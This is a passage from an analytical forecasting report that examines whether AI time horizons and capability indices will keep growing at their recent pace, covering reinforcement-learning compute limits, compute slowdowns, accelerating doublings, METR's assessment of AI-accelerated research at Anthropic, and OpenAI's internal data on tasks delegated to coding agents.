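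A tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase a year, which can't continue once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of total training compute. Epoch AI's figures suggest roughly when that would happen. DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as o1, used around 6 × 10²³ operations in its reasoning stage, or about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶, at least 170 times as much. If reasoning compute grew a thousandfold a year and total compute fourfold, reasoning compute would catch up in about 11 months, or in 8 or 15 months if each tenfold increase took three or five months instead of four. R1 was released in January 2025, so reinforcement learning would catch up between the autumn of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Epoch AI also expected it to take perhaps a year.

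After that, reasoning compute could grow only as fast as total compute. In OpenAI's published charts, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds roughly the same number of points to a model's score. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold steps and a fourfold increase is 0.6 of one, so the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning would fall to about a fifth of their earlier rate.

Ord estimated how much each of those steps is worth. In OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer questions raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half as large, so matching the first takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. A later chart combining o1 and o3 fits this pattern, with the score rising from about 26% to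 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

Ord's rule can also be checked against later models. Since o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, the rule implies that o1 would need about three times as much text to match o3, which is what OpenAI's comparison shows. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on tests of software repair and science. Ord infers that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, though OpenAI has not published the amount.

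Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds more to total training compute when a company already does a lot of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. If it uses as much as pre-training, as xAI's launch chart suggested for Grok 4 in July 2025, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord estimated in November 2025 that companies had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. He expected a further 10- or 100-fold increase beyond GPT-5 to bring "another jump or two", after which companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning without greatly increasing total training compute.

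At the pace from o1 to o3, a hundredfold increase takes eight months, so one that began with GPT-5's release in August 2025 would end in April 2026. Ord's argument therefore implies a slowdown from about spring 2026, unless something else makes up for the lost growth.

But Ord's exchange rate comes mostly from OpenAI's own models and a few benchmarks, and it holds only for a given training method. Better practice problems or a better pre-trained model could make each step worth more. Epoch AI also says that most of the progress in reasoning models may have come from better data and algorithms, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slows. Progress could instead slow if companies run out of suitable problems, or if they have to spend so much on experiments that they can't scale training as far as the compute for a single run suggests. Epoch AI was unsure how well reasoning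 training would carry over to work outside mathematics and coding.

### The jump and the slope in the Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on METR's choice of tasks. The test for a break in 2024 that produced the odds in the previous section found that the index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. When Epoch AI resampled the data, 90% of the results put the speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold and the break between March 2023 and August 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the index, also found a break in April 2024, but the slope rose 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold rise that the paper counted as an acceleration. The two results use much the same data, so they are not independent.

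The test dates the break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and even the latest date in its range is three weeks before them. These dates don't show that something else caused the faster growth, because the test would put the break too early even if reasoning models were the only cause. It joins its two lines at the break, so it can't represent a jump. If the index jumped in September 2024 and then rose more steeply, the best joined line would steepen earlier to reach the higher level in time.

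Epoch AI avoided this problem in an analysis of data up to September 2026 by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other line at about 132.6. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024, so fitting one connected line to data with a jump in September would produce a bend in roughly spring 2024.

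The 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. By June 2026, when the reasoning line ends, its lead over the extended slower line had grown to 18.2 points. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that lead, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

The size of the jump is uncertain because models of both kinds scatter widely around their trend lines. For a new record-setting model on that September day, Epoch AI's 90% prediction intervals were about 133 to 141 for reasoning models and 127 to 138 for the others. The last model on the slower line is GPT-4.5, from February 2025, and Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model. Extending that line to 2026 therefore means guessing what companies would have achieved without reasoning training.

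The line between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also blurred. Epoch AI suspects that xAI trained the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 on text from reasoning models, because it did so well on a mathematics exam. If other companies did the same, some of the gains on the slower non-reasoning trend came from reasoning training too. Epoch AI's April 2026 report also notes that companies began to use more reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and more compute per answer within the same few months, so we can't tell from a faster trend after that point which of these changes caused it.

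The index has shown no clear sign of slowing since then. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The later figure should have been lower if the speed-up had ended around the end of 2025, when reinforcement learning was due to catch up with total compute.

Claude Fable 5 still held the record in mid-August 2026, when the extended trend line was two points above it. A slowdown would begin this way, but o1 held its record for more than three months and the trend continued afterwards.

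### The jump and the slope in time horizons

METR's data allow a more direct estimate of the jump. In figures republished by Epoch AI, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9.2 minutes on TH1, and o1, released a month later, had one of 39.2 minutes, which is 2.1 doublings longer. If o1 was built on GPT-4o without much more training compute, most of that difference is probably due to reasoning. The jump in the frontier was smaller, because GPT-4o was not the best non-reasoning model at the time. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about five points higher on the Capabilities Index.

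Growth stayed faster than the old pace after that jump. On the same suite, METR measured a horizon of 39 minutes for o1 and 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 342 days later, which is a doubling every 119 days. At the old pace of 207 days per doubling, the horizon would have reached only about two hours. Both models are reasoning models, so the arrival of reasoning can't explain the growth between them.

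A jump could also have come later, at o3's release. Greenblatt's estimates for 2024 and 2025 seem to show a steady speed-up, but he noted in August 2025 that the data also fit a one-time bump at that release, followed by growth close to the historical average. The horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 91 minutes for o3 in 51 days, a rate of one doubling every 72 days. It then rose to 137 minutes for GPT-5 in 113 days, a rate of one doubling every 192 days.

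He expected the slower pace to continue, with horizons doubling about every 170 days over the next two years and reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. Companies had scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal and had completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, yet none of this had produced a very large jump. He thought reinforcement learning might have diminishing returns on a fixed pre-trained model, and pre-training itself seemed to be yielding smaller gains than before.

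Greenblatt put the chance of AI reaching an 80% time horizon of one month by the start of 2028 at about 25%, because that would require the horizon to double every 96 days. This estimate was his main reason for lowering his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

Models released since o3 mostly suggest that it was not a one-off jump. On TH1, Opus 4.5's horizon was more than double that of GPT-5, released 109 days earlier, and growth was faster between those two models than from o3 to GPT-5. On TH1.1, growth was slower from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 (188 days per doubling) than from o3 to GPT-5 (137 days). Periods of three or four months are too short to show whether growth has slowed, because changing the tasks can reverse the result.

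Comparisons over longer periods are more informative. On TH1.1, o3's horizon was 121 minutes. Growth at the long-window rate would have raised the best horizon to 5.7 hours by February 2026. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the lower end of its interval is 5.3 hours, so this comparison alone can't rule out a return to the long-window rate. By mid-September 2026, that rate would have given 12.5 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours, it was 1.7 doublings above the long-window trend and about one doubling above Greenblatt's 170-day forecast, starting that forecast from GPT-5's TH1.1 horizon.

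On the WeirdML benchmark, reinforcement-learned reasoning looks like a one-off jump. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon doubled about every 5.4 months from GPT-4, in June 2023, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a year later. With o1-preview, it then more than tripled in under three months, from 1.9 hours to 6.2, which is about 1.2 doublings more than the earlier pace would have produced. After that it doubled every 6.5 months, no faster than before the jump. The intervals for single models are wide, however, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs from about one hour to 3.5.

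Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a change in pace. Epoch suggests the pace may have stayed steady because companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on setups like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no outside tools.

If that explanation is right, the difference between the benchmarks is evidence about what caused the speed-up. Longer chains of thought help on almost any hard problem, so they would cause a jump on both METR's tasks and WeirdML. Practice on long tasks with tools would help mainly on tasks like METR's, where it would make the slope steeper. The lasting part of the speed-up would then apply only to work that companies can turn into practice tasks. All three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics,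 where a program can check the answer.

### What the fast trend of late 2026 rules out

A one-off jump in late 2024 is very unlikely to explain recent progress on METR's tasks. Two years after o1-preview, the best models' time horizons were well above what we would expect from a single jump followed by a return to a seven-month doubling time. A temporary speed-up that ended in 2025 also fits poorly, because both the Capabilities Index and time horizons kept rising quickly in 2026.

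These results do not show that reinforcement learning alone can sustain the pace, because by late 2026 AI models were speeding up AI research. METR had unusually good access to one company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI.

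In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the baseline for that comparison as March 2024 to October 2025, which includes the first year of reasoning models. The doubled pace therefore comes on top of most of the speed-up from reasoning models.

These estimates allow a rough test of whether the older sources of progress had faded. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution sped up progress about 1.7-fold. If the total speedup is twofold, the other sources combined were running at about 1.2 times their 2024–2025 pace. Those sources include reinforcement learning, extra compute and better pre-training. Reinforcement learning's contribution could have fallen while the others rose, but their combined pace shows no sign of the fade that the compute argument predicts.

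The calculation is sensitive to the share METR assigned to AI. If progress had doubled but AI alone had sped it up 2.5-fold, the other sources would have slowed by a fifth. Outsiders can't check the split, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. These figures describe Anthropic's overall progress, so they may not carry over to time horizons.

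The gains from reinforcement learning that took little compute may therefore have run out in 2026, as expected, and AI-assisted research may have replaced them. On a chart, this would look the same as a single lasting change of pace, but the two explanations lead to different forecasts. A pace that depends on scaling up reinforcement learning should slow when compute growth slows, while one that depends on AI-assisted research could increase as the models improve.

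Most of this uncertainty no longer affects the date for a work-month target much. Assuming the fast pace lasted until December 2026, the forecast starting from Opus 4.6 is September 2027 if growth then returned to the old rate and June 2027 if the fast pace continued. For a work-year target, the same two assumptions give August 2029 and September 2028, a difference of 11 months.

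## Will the doubling time stay constant long enough to extrapolate?

The constant-rate formula multiplies the number of doublings left by a single doubling time, so it fails if growth slows or speeds up before the horizon reaches the target. Companies may not be able to keep adding computing power as fast as they have, which would lengthen the doubling time. The doubling time would shorten if each doubling were easier than the one before, or if AI sped up the research that improves AI.

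### Slower growth in compute

The compute that AI companies use and the time horizon have both grown exponentially since 2019. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how the horizon depends on compute, and uses this to estimate what would happen to the horizon if compute growth slowed.

In their model the horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. They find them faster when they have more compute to experiment with, and more slowly as the easy ideas run out. If compute for experiments grows exponentially, the gains from algorithms soon grow exponentially too, at a proportional rate. Both parts of effective compute then follow the growth of compute:

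growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + *r*) × growth rate of compute

γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. *r* is the growth rate of the algorithmic gains divided by the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use a value of about 0.95 for *r* at OpenAI, so the horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. This is close to OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when its horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon also halves, and the doubling time doubles.

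For this to hold in the future, γ has to stay constant as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues tested whether it does on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each company trained the different-sized models in its family in much the same way, so compute varies while the algorithms stay roughly fixed. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

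On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after correcting for the larger models having been trained on too little text for their size. At the estimated slope, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The points level off slightly at the top and come from only two families, so Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

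They then put OpenAI's own spending forecasts into the model, so compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings before them fall in the slow period. If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

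OpenAI has since revised those forecasts, but the newer ones also imply a slowdown. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter relaying figures from The Information, the company expected to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, $65 billion in 2027 and $440 billion in total through 2030. If that total starts with 2026, it leaves about $343 billion for 2028 through 2030. Spending would double in 2027 and then grow by only about 30% a year. Cheaper hardware would make compute grow faster than spending both before and after the slowdown.

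The model leaves out AI's own contribution to research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress in algorithms is limited only by compute for experiments, so adding researchers, human or AI, does not speed it up. They state that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more compute. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model, whose number at OpenAI has grown about 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

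The appendix also allows a rough estimate of how much AI labour would offset the slowdown. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the research workforce would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. No company could hire that fast, but AI might supply the labour. A one-time tenfold increase in labour would offset about a year and a half of the slowdown.

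### When each doubling is easier than the last

If an AI succeeded more than half the time at tasks of every length, its 50% time horizon would be infinite. The previous section's formula for error correction gives the same result for a model that corrects all its mistakes.

A time horizon that doubles at a fixed interval never becomes infinite. If anyone ever builds an AI that can handle tasks of any length, growth must therefore be superexponential at some point, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. This argument doesn't show when the doublings would start to speed up. A forecaster with a target of one work-year needs to know whether that happens before the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, and the argument holds equally well if it happens later.

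The AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, has a parameter for this called the "doubling difficulty growth factor". Suppose the next doubling takes *d* days and each one after it takes *g* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

*d* × (1 − *g*ⁿ) / (1 − *g*)

days. When *g* is 1, the doublings all take *d* days and growth is exponential. When *g* is above 1, they get slower. When *g* is below 1, the total never exceeds *d*/(1 − *g*), however many doublings there are. With *g* at 0.9 and *d* at 130.8 days, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,308 days, or about 3.6 years. The AI Futures Model measures the difficulty of a doubling in effective compute instead of days, so its dates also depend on how fast effective compute grows.

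In METR's February 2026 note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa reports that this one factor could move the model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The Automated Coder is the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The range is this wide partly because the model assumes that compute growth slows after 2030. If doublings do not get easier, many of them will remain when that happens, and each will then take longer.

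METR's evidence against superexponential growth is that an exponential fitted its original data, up to the spring of 2025, better than a hyperbola did. That test ruled out only a steep curve. In a simple hyperbola, the time left before the horizon becomes infinite halves with every doubling, so each doubling takes half as long as the last (*g* = 0.5). With a *g* of 0.9 or 0.95, growth accelerates far more gradually, which would be hard to detect in a dozen noisy points.

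The data since then show faster growth, but they are not enough to determine *g* precisely. In the TH1.1 series, a doubling took 222 days on average between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and 151 days between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If that change was gradual, each doubling took about 6% less time than the one before, and *g* is about 0.94. On TH1, the same two averages are 203 and 172 days, and *g* is about 0.975. If the next doubling takes 130.8 days, the horizon becomes infinite in 2032 with a *g* of 0.94 and in 2040 with a *g* of 0.975. Changing METR's tasks therefore moves the date by eight years, even though the AI models are the same. The speedup may also not have been gradual, since a single change of pace in 2024 fits the same averages.

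Kwa draws a similar conclusion. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the value of the factor, and that rough estimates of more direct quantities, such as how much AI speeds up research, would give much tighter ranges. His model drops the time horizon and has 8 parameters instead of 33. He assumes that the share of research tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and he rules out superexponential growth to be conservative. His median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032, even though compute growth also slows after 2029 in his model. Unlike Whitfill and colleagues, he counts the labour that AI adds.

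### AI that speeds up AI research

METR gathered direct evidence on that labour from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when it studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company had invited METR in, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

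METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had about doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. The main public measurement behind it is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

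The estimate depends a lot on how the scores are analysed. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. This counts against the compute model, because if horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, progress could not have doubled while compute stayed on its trend. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further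 acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

The biggest obstacle to judging all this from outside is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, but not to publish the redacted material. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

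Cotra, who took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic seems to have already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

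Cotra also calculates how much AI must be helping researchers for overall progress to double. Training compute has kept to its trend, so better algorithms must supply all the extra growth. Algorithmic progress would have to triple if compute and algorithms had contributed equally before, or rise 2.5-fold if algorithms had contributed twice as much as compute. She uses a range of two- to threefold.

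Better algorithms require compute for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of progress varies with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling the rate would then take four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that the gain in labour needed today is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

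The answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour a weight of two thirds, which lowers the range from four- to ninefold to about three- to fivefold. Kwa puts the weight at 35% at most, and at 35% the range is 7- to 23-fold. The staff's twelvefold estimate is within Kwa's range and above the other two, but people are bad at judging how much a tool speeds them up.

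Cotra's reasoning also implies that a doubled pace of progress is hard to hold steady. At that pace, ideas get harder to find more quickly, and companies can hire only so many people, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new rate. Progress falls back towards the old pace if that contribution stalls, and speeds up again if it grows faster than needed. Her naive extrapolation of this compounding speedup leads to superintelligence within a year.

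Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI progress could feed on itself, is more cautious about compounding. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds it much more likely than before that AI will soon fully automate AI research, because AI is better at it than he had realised and is improving faster. He finds it only somewhat more likely that progress would then accelerate by itself. That acceleration requires better AI to supply more research labour, the labour to produce more research, and the research to produce better AI, with enough gain at each step to speed up the next round.

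He thinks the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the link from labour to research, because compute for experiments may become a bottleneck. A twofold speed-up with no acceleration in compute rules out the strongest version of that worry, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so discovering them would depend on compute growth. Even without compounding, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

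### Could a larger model explain the rise?

Anthropic introduced a larger class of model, Mythos, in 2026. A bigger model can raise scores immediately without changing the pace of research, so part of the rise in the index may be a one-off jump.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, refitted the published index points with this in mind. One fit, with a jump at Mythos, gave a slope afterwards 1.63 times the earlier one. Another, which allowed ten weeks for the new model to start helping researchers, gave 1.69 times. dprkay accepts that METR had shown there was not *only* a jump. Their own guess is that the pace is now about doubled but was nearer 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

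Mowshowitz thinks a jump, with no other change in pace, could explain the public models alone. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper line. Including the latest of them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. The dispute over whether the speedup is 1.63 or 2 times matters little for dates. If the time horizon speeds up as much as the index has, a doubling time of 130.8 days falls to 80 days with a speedup of 1.63 and to 65 days with a speedup of 2. The difference over five doublings is two and a half months.

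A different objection, with larger consequences, appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has added to since that year. After METR's report, the blogger pointed out that the industry's frontier had sped up once, about twofold, in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's own models showed no such change until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar amount. On this reading, Anthropic has made the gains from reinforcement learning that OpenAI made a year earlier, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024. A forecaster who halves a doubling time already estimated from a recent window would then count the same speed-up twice.

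Time horizons offer a rough test. The TH1.1 doubling time is 88.6 days for models released since 2024, nearly the same period as METR's baseline at Anthropic. If the growth rate had doubled in October 2025, the longest time horizon should have grown from Opus 4.5's five hours to more than 500 hours by mid-September 2026. With the 1.4-fold speed-up that METR found across all developers, it should have reached about 130 hours. According to reports on METR's November update, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can complete tasks that take about a work week.

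If that means 40 hours, the horizon doubled about every 101 days between the two models, slightly slower than the baseline. The comparison is weak, because METR measured the two models on different tasks, and Anthropic's best models may have been ahead of GPT-6 Astra. But it fits nostalgebraist's reading better than it fits a second doubling of the pace across the industry.

### How these effects compare with the choice of window

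The table applies each change to the forecast that starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. In the compute row, the horizon grows half as fast from January 2028 onward. In the difficulty rows, each doubling takes 10% less time (*g* = 0.9) or 10% more time (*g* = 1.1) than the one before. In the last row, the horizon grows twice as fast from November 2026 onward.

| Assumption | Work-month, 196.5 days | Work-month, 130.8 days | Work-year, 196.5 days | Work-year, 130.8 days |
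|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | February 2028 | June 2027 | January 2030 | September 2028 |
| Compute slows from 2028 | April 2028 | June 2027 | February 2032 | June 2029 |
| Doublings get easier | November 2027 | April 2027 | January 2029 | January 2028 |
| Doublings get harder | June 2028 | August 2027 | August 2031 | October 2029 |
| AI doubles the pace | June 2027 | February 2027 | June 2028 | October 2027 |

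Using the recent window instead of the long one moves the work-month date by eight months and the work-year date by 16. Among the other changes, only AI doubling the pace moves the work-month date by that much, and only at the slow rate, but several move the work-year date by close to 16 months or more. Slower compute growth delays the work-year date by 25 months if the horizon was doubling every 196.5 days, but by only nine if it was doubling every 130.8, because the faster trend completes most of its doublings before compute growth slows.

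If AI doubled the pace of progress, the doubling time would fall from 130.8 days to about 65. Using the recent window instead of the long one shortens the estimated doubling time by a similar amount, 66 days. Whether AI has permanently doubled the pace therefore matters about as much to a forecast as the choice of window.

Compounding has a limited effect at this range, because the time horizon would reach a work-year before much acceleration had built up. If the pace doubled in November 2026 and again every year after that, the work-year date at the recent rate would move from October to July 2027. Only targets much further away than a work-year can produce swings like the 21 years that Kwa found in the AI Futures Model.

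## Does AI work inside the companies improve at the same rate?

METR's doubling times are based on tasks that have clear instructions and, mostly, answers that a program can check. Companies find it easiest to apply reinforcement learning to such tasks. Newsroom America notes that the method is less suited to work whose results are vague or slow to appear, such as deciding what to study next. AI may therefore improve faster on METR's tasks than on the rest of a researcher's job.

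To learn whether AI's time horizon on real research doubles as fast as its horizon on METR's tasks, researchers need to measure the same kind of real work at two or more dates. Finding that AI does worse on real research than on benchmarks isn't enough. If its horizon on real work is always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, both double at the same rate, and the forecast date is later by a fixed amount. If the horizon on real work doubles more slowly, a forecast that uses METR's doubling time will be too early, and the error grows with the distance to the target.

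### OpenAI's records of delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports on tasks that the company's research staff gave to coding agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and grouped the tasks into bands by how long a person would probably need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the data lean towards work that someone can check, though less strongly than METR's tasks do.

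Success rates generally rose between January and July, but the successes include tasks where a researcher stepped in to help. Researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition requires human direction, so a system could meet it and still need frequent interventions.

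OpenAI published a second report under the same main title on 18 November, with an updated method. It gave the share of tasks that agents finished with no human help, which makes it closer to METR's measure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two bands:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
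| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

### The growth rate these figures imply

METR's logistic curve can turn these percentages into a rough time horizon. If we take the middle of the two bands as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, tasks in the upper band are about twice as long. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 in the lower band and 0.15 in the upper one. The odds halved when the task length doubled, so *β* was 1 and the 50% horizon was about 51 minutes. In October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, which gives a *β* of about 0.66 and a horizon of about 2.2 hours.

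That is 1.4 doublings in seven months, or one every five months. METR's October fit to models since 2023 gives a doubling time of a little over four months, and the long-window estimate is about six and a half. If *β* had stayed at 1, the lower band would imply a doubling every 4.6 months and the upper band one every 3.8. At the 50% level, then, OpenAI's data show AI performance on real work improving at close to the recent benchmark rate.

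This estimate depends on researchers having delegated similar tasks in March and October, and OpenAI warns that they may not have. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. Success also varied widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models.

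If researchers had replaced a tenth of the lower band's tasks with monitoring work between March and October, and the tasks they dropped had been as hard as serving code, the success rate would have risen by about five points with no improvement in the models. Without those five points, the lower band's doubling time would be 5.7 months instead of 4.6. Monitoring did take up a growing amount of agent work during 2026, so some of the measured improvement probably comes from the change in tasks.

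But researchers may also hand over harder tasks of the same length as they come to trust the agents, which would hide progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports on individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Those users are outside OpenAI, but OpenAI saw the same move towards longer and higher-level tasks among its own researchers. Sorting the tasks by length removes only part of this effect, so the true rate could be faster or slower than one doubling every five months.

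### Naam's critique

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He compares 80% time horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal data with those calculated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, the calculated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons from the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times as long as the internal ones.

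Naam also estimates that the best model on 1 September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 133-fold ratio is about four times the 33-fold one, probably because it compares OpenAI's agents with the strongest model from any company. The 33-fold ratio is the better measure of how far real work lags behind benchmarks.

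He also claims that the gap is widening. From June to October, he writes, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right and the trend continues, horizons on real work take longer to double than the benchmark doubling time suggests.

The two bands in the November report appear to fit this claim. Extending their curves to 80% success gives a horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which would be a doubling every 19 months. The 50% horizon grew quickly while the 80% horizon hardly grew because the October curve is flatter, meaning that agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

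However, the 80% horizon is too sensitive to small changes in either success rate to support a growth rate, because it lies far below both bands. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes. At 38%, it would have been 7 minutes. The 50% horizon would have stayed between 2.0 and 2.3 hours in both cases.

Four months is also a short time to see a difference. At METR's recent pace, the horizon should grow about 1.9-fold from June to October, and at the long-window pace about 1.5-fold. During the same period, from 7 August, OpenAI's security restrictions confined its new model, Astra, to more secure research environments, which may have kept many researchers from using their best agent.

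### Impossible tasks, the index and Anthropic

One of three objections Naam lists from his critics is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible. METR mostly avoids such tasks, because people have completed many of the tasks in its suite, but a researcher may delegate one. Impossible tasks have an outsized effect on the 80% horizon. With a *β* of 1, if 10% of delegated tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is half as long as it would otherwise be. If 19.4% are impossible, it is 1/33 as long, and above 20% no agent can reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

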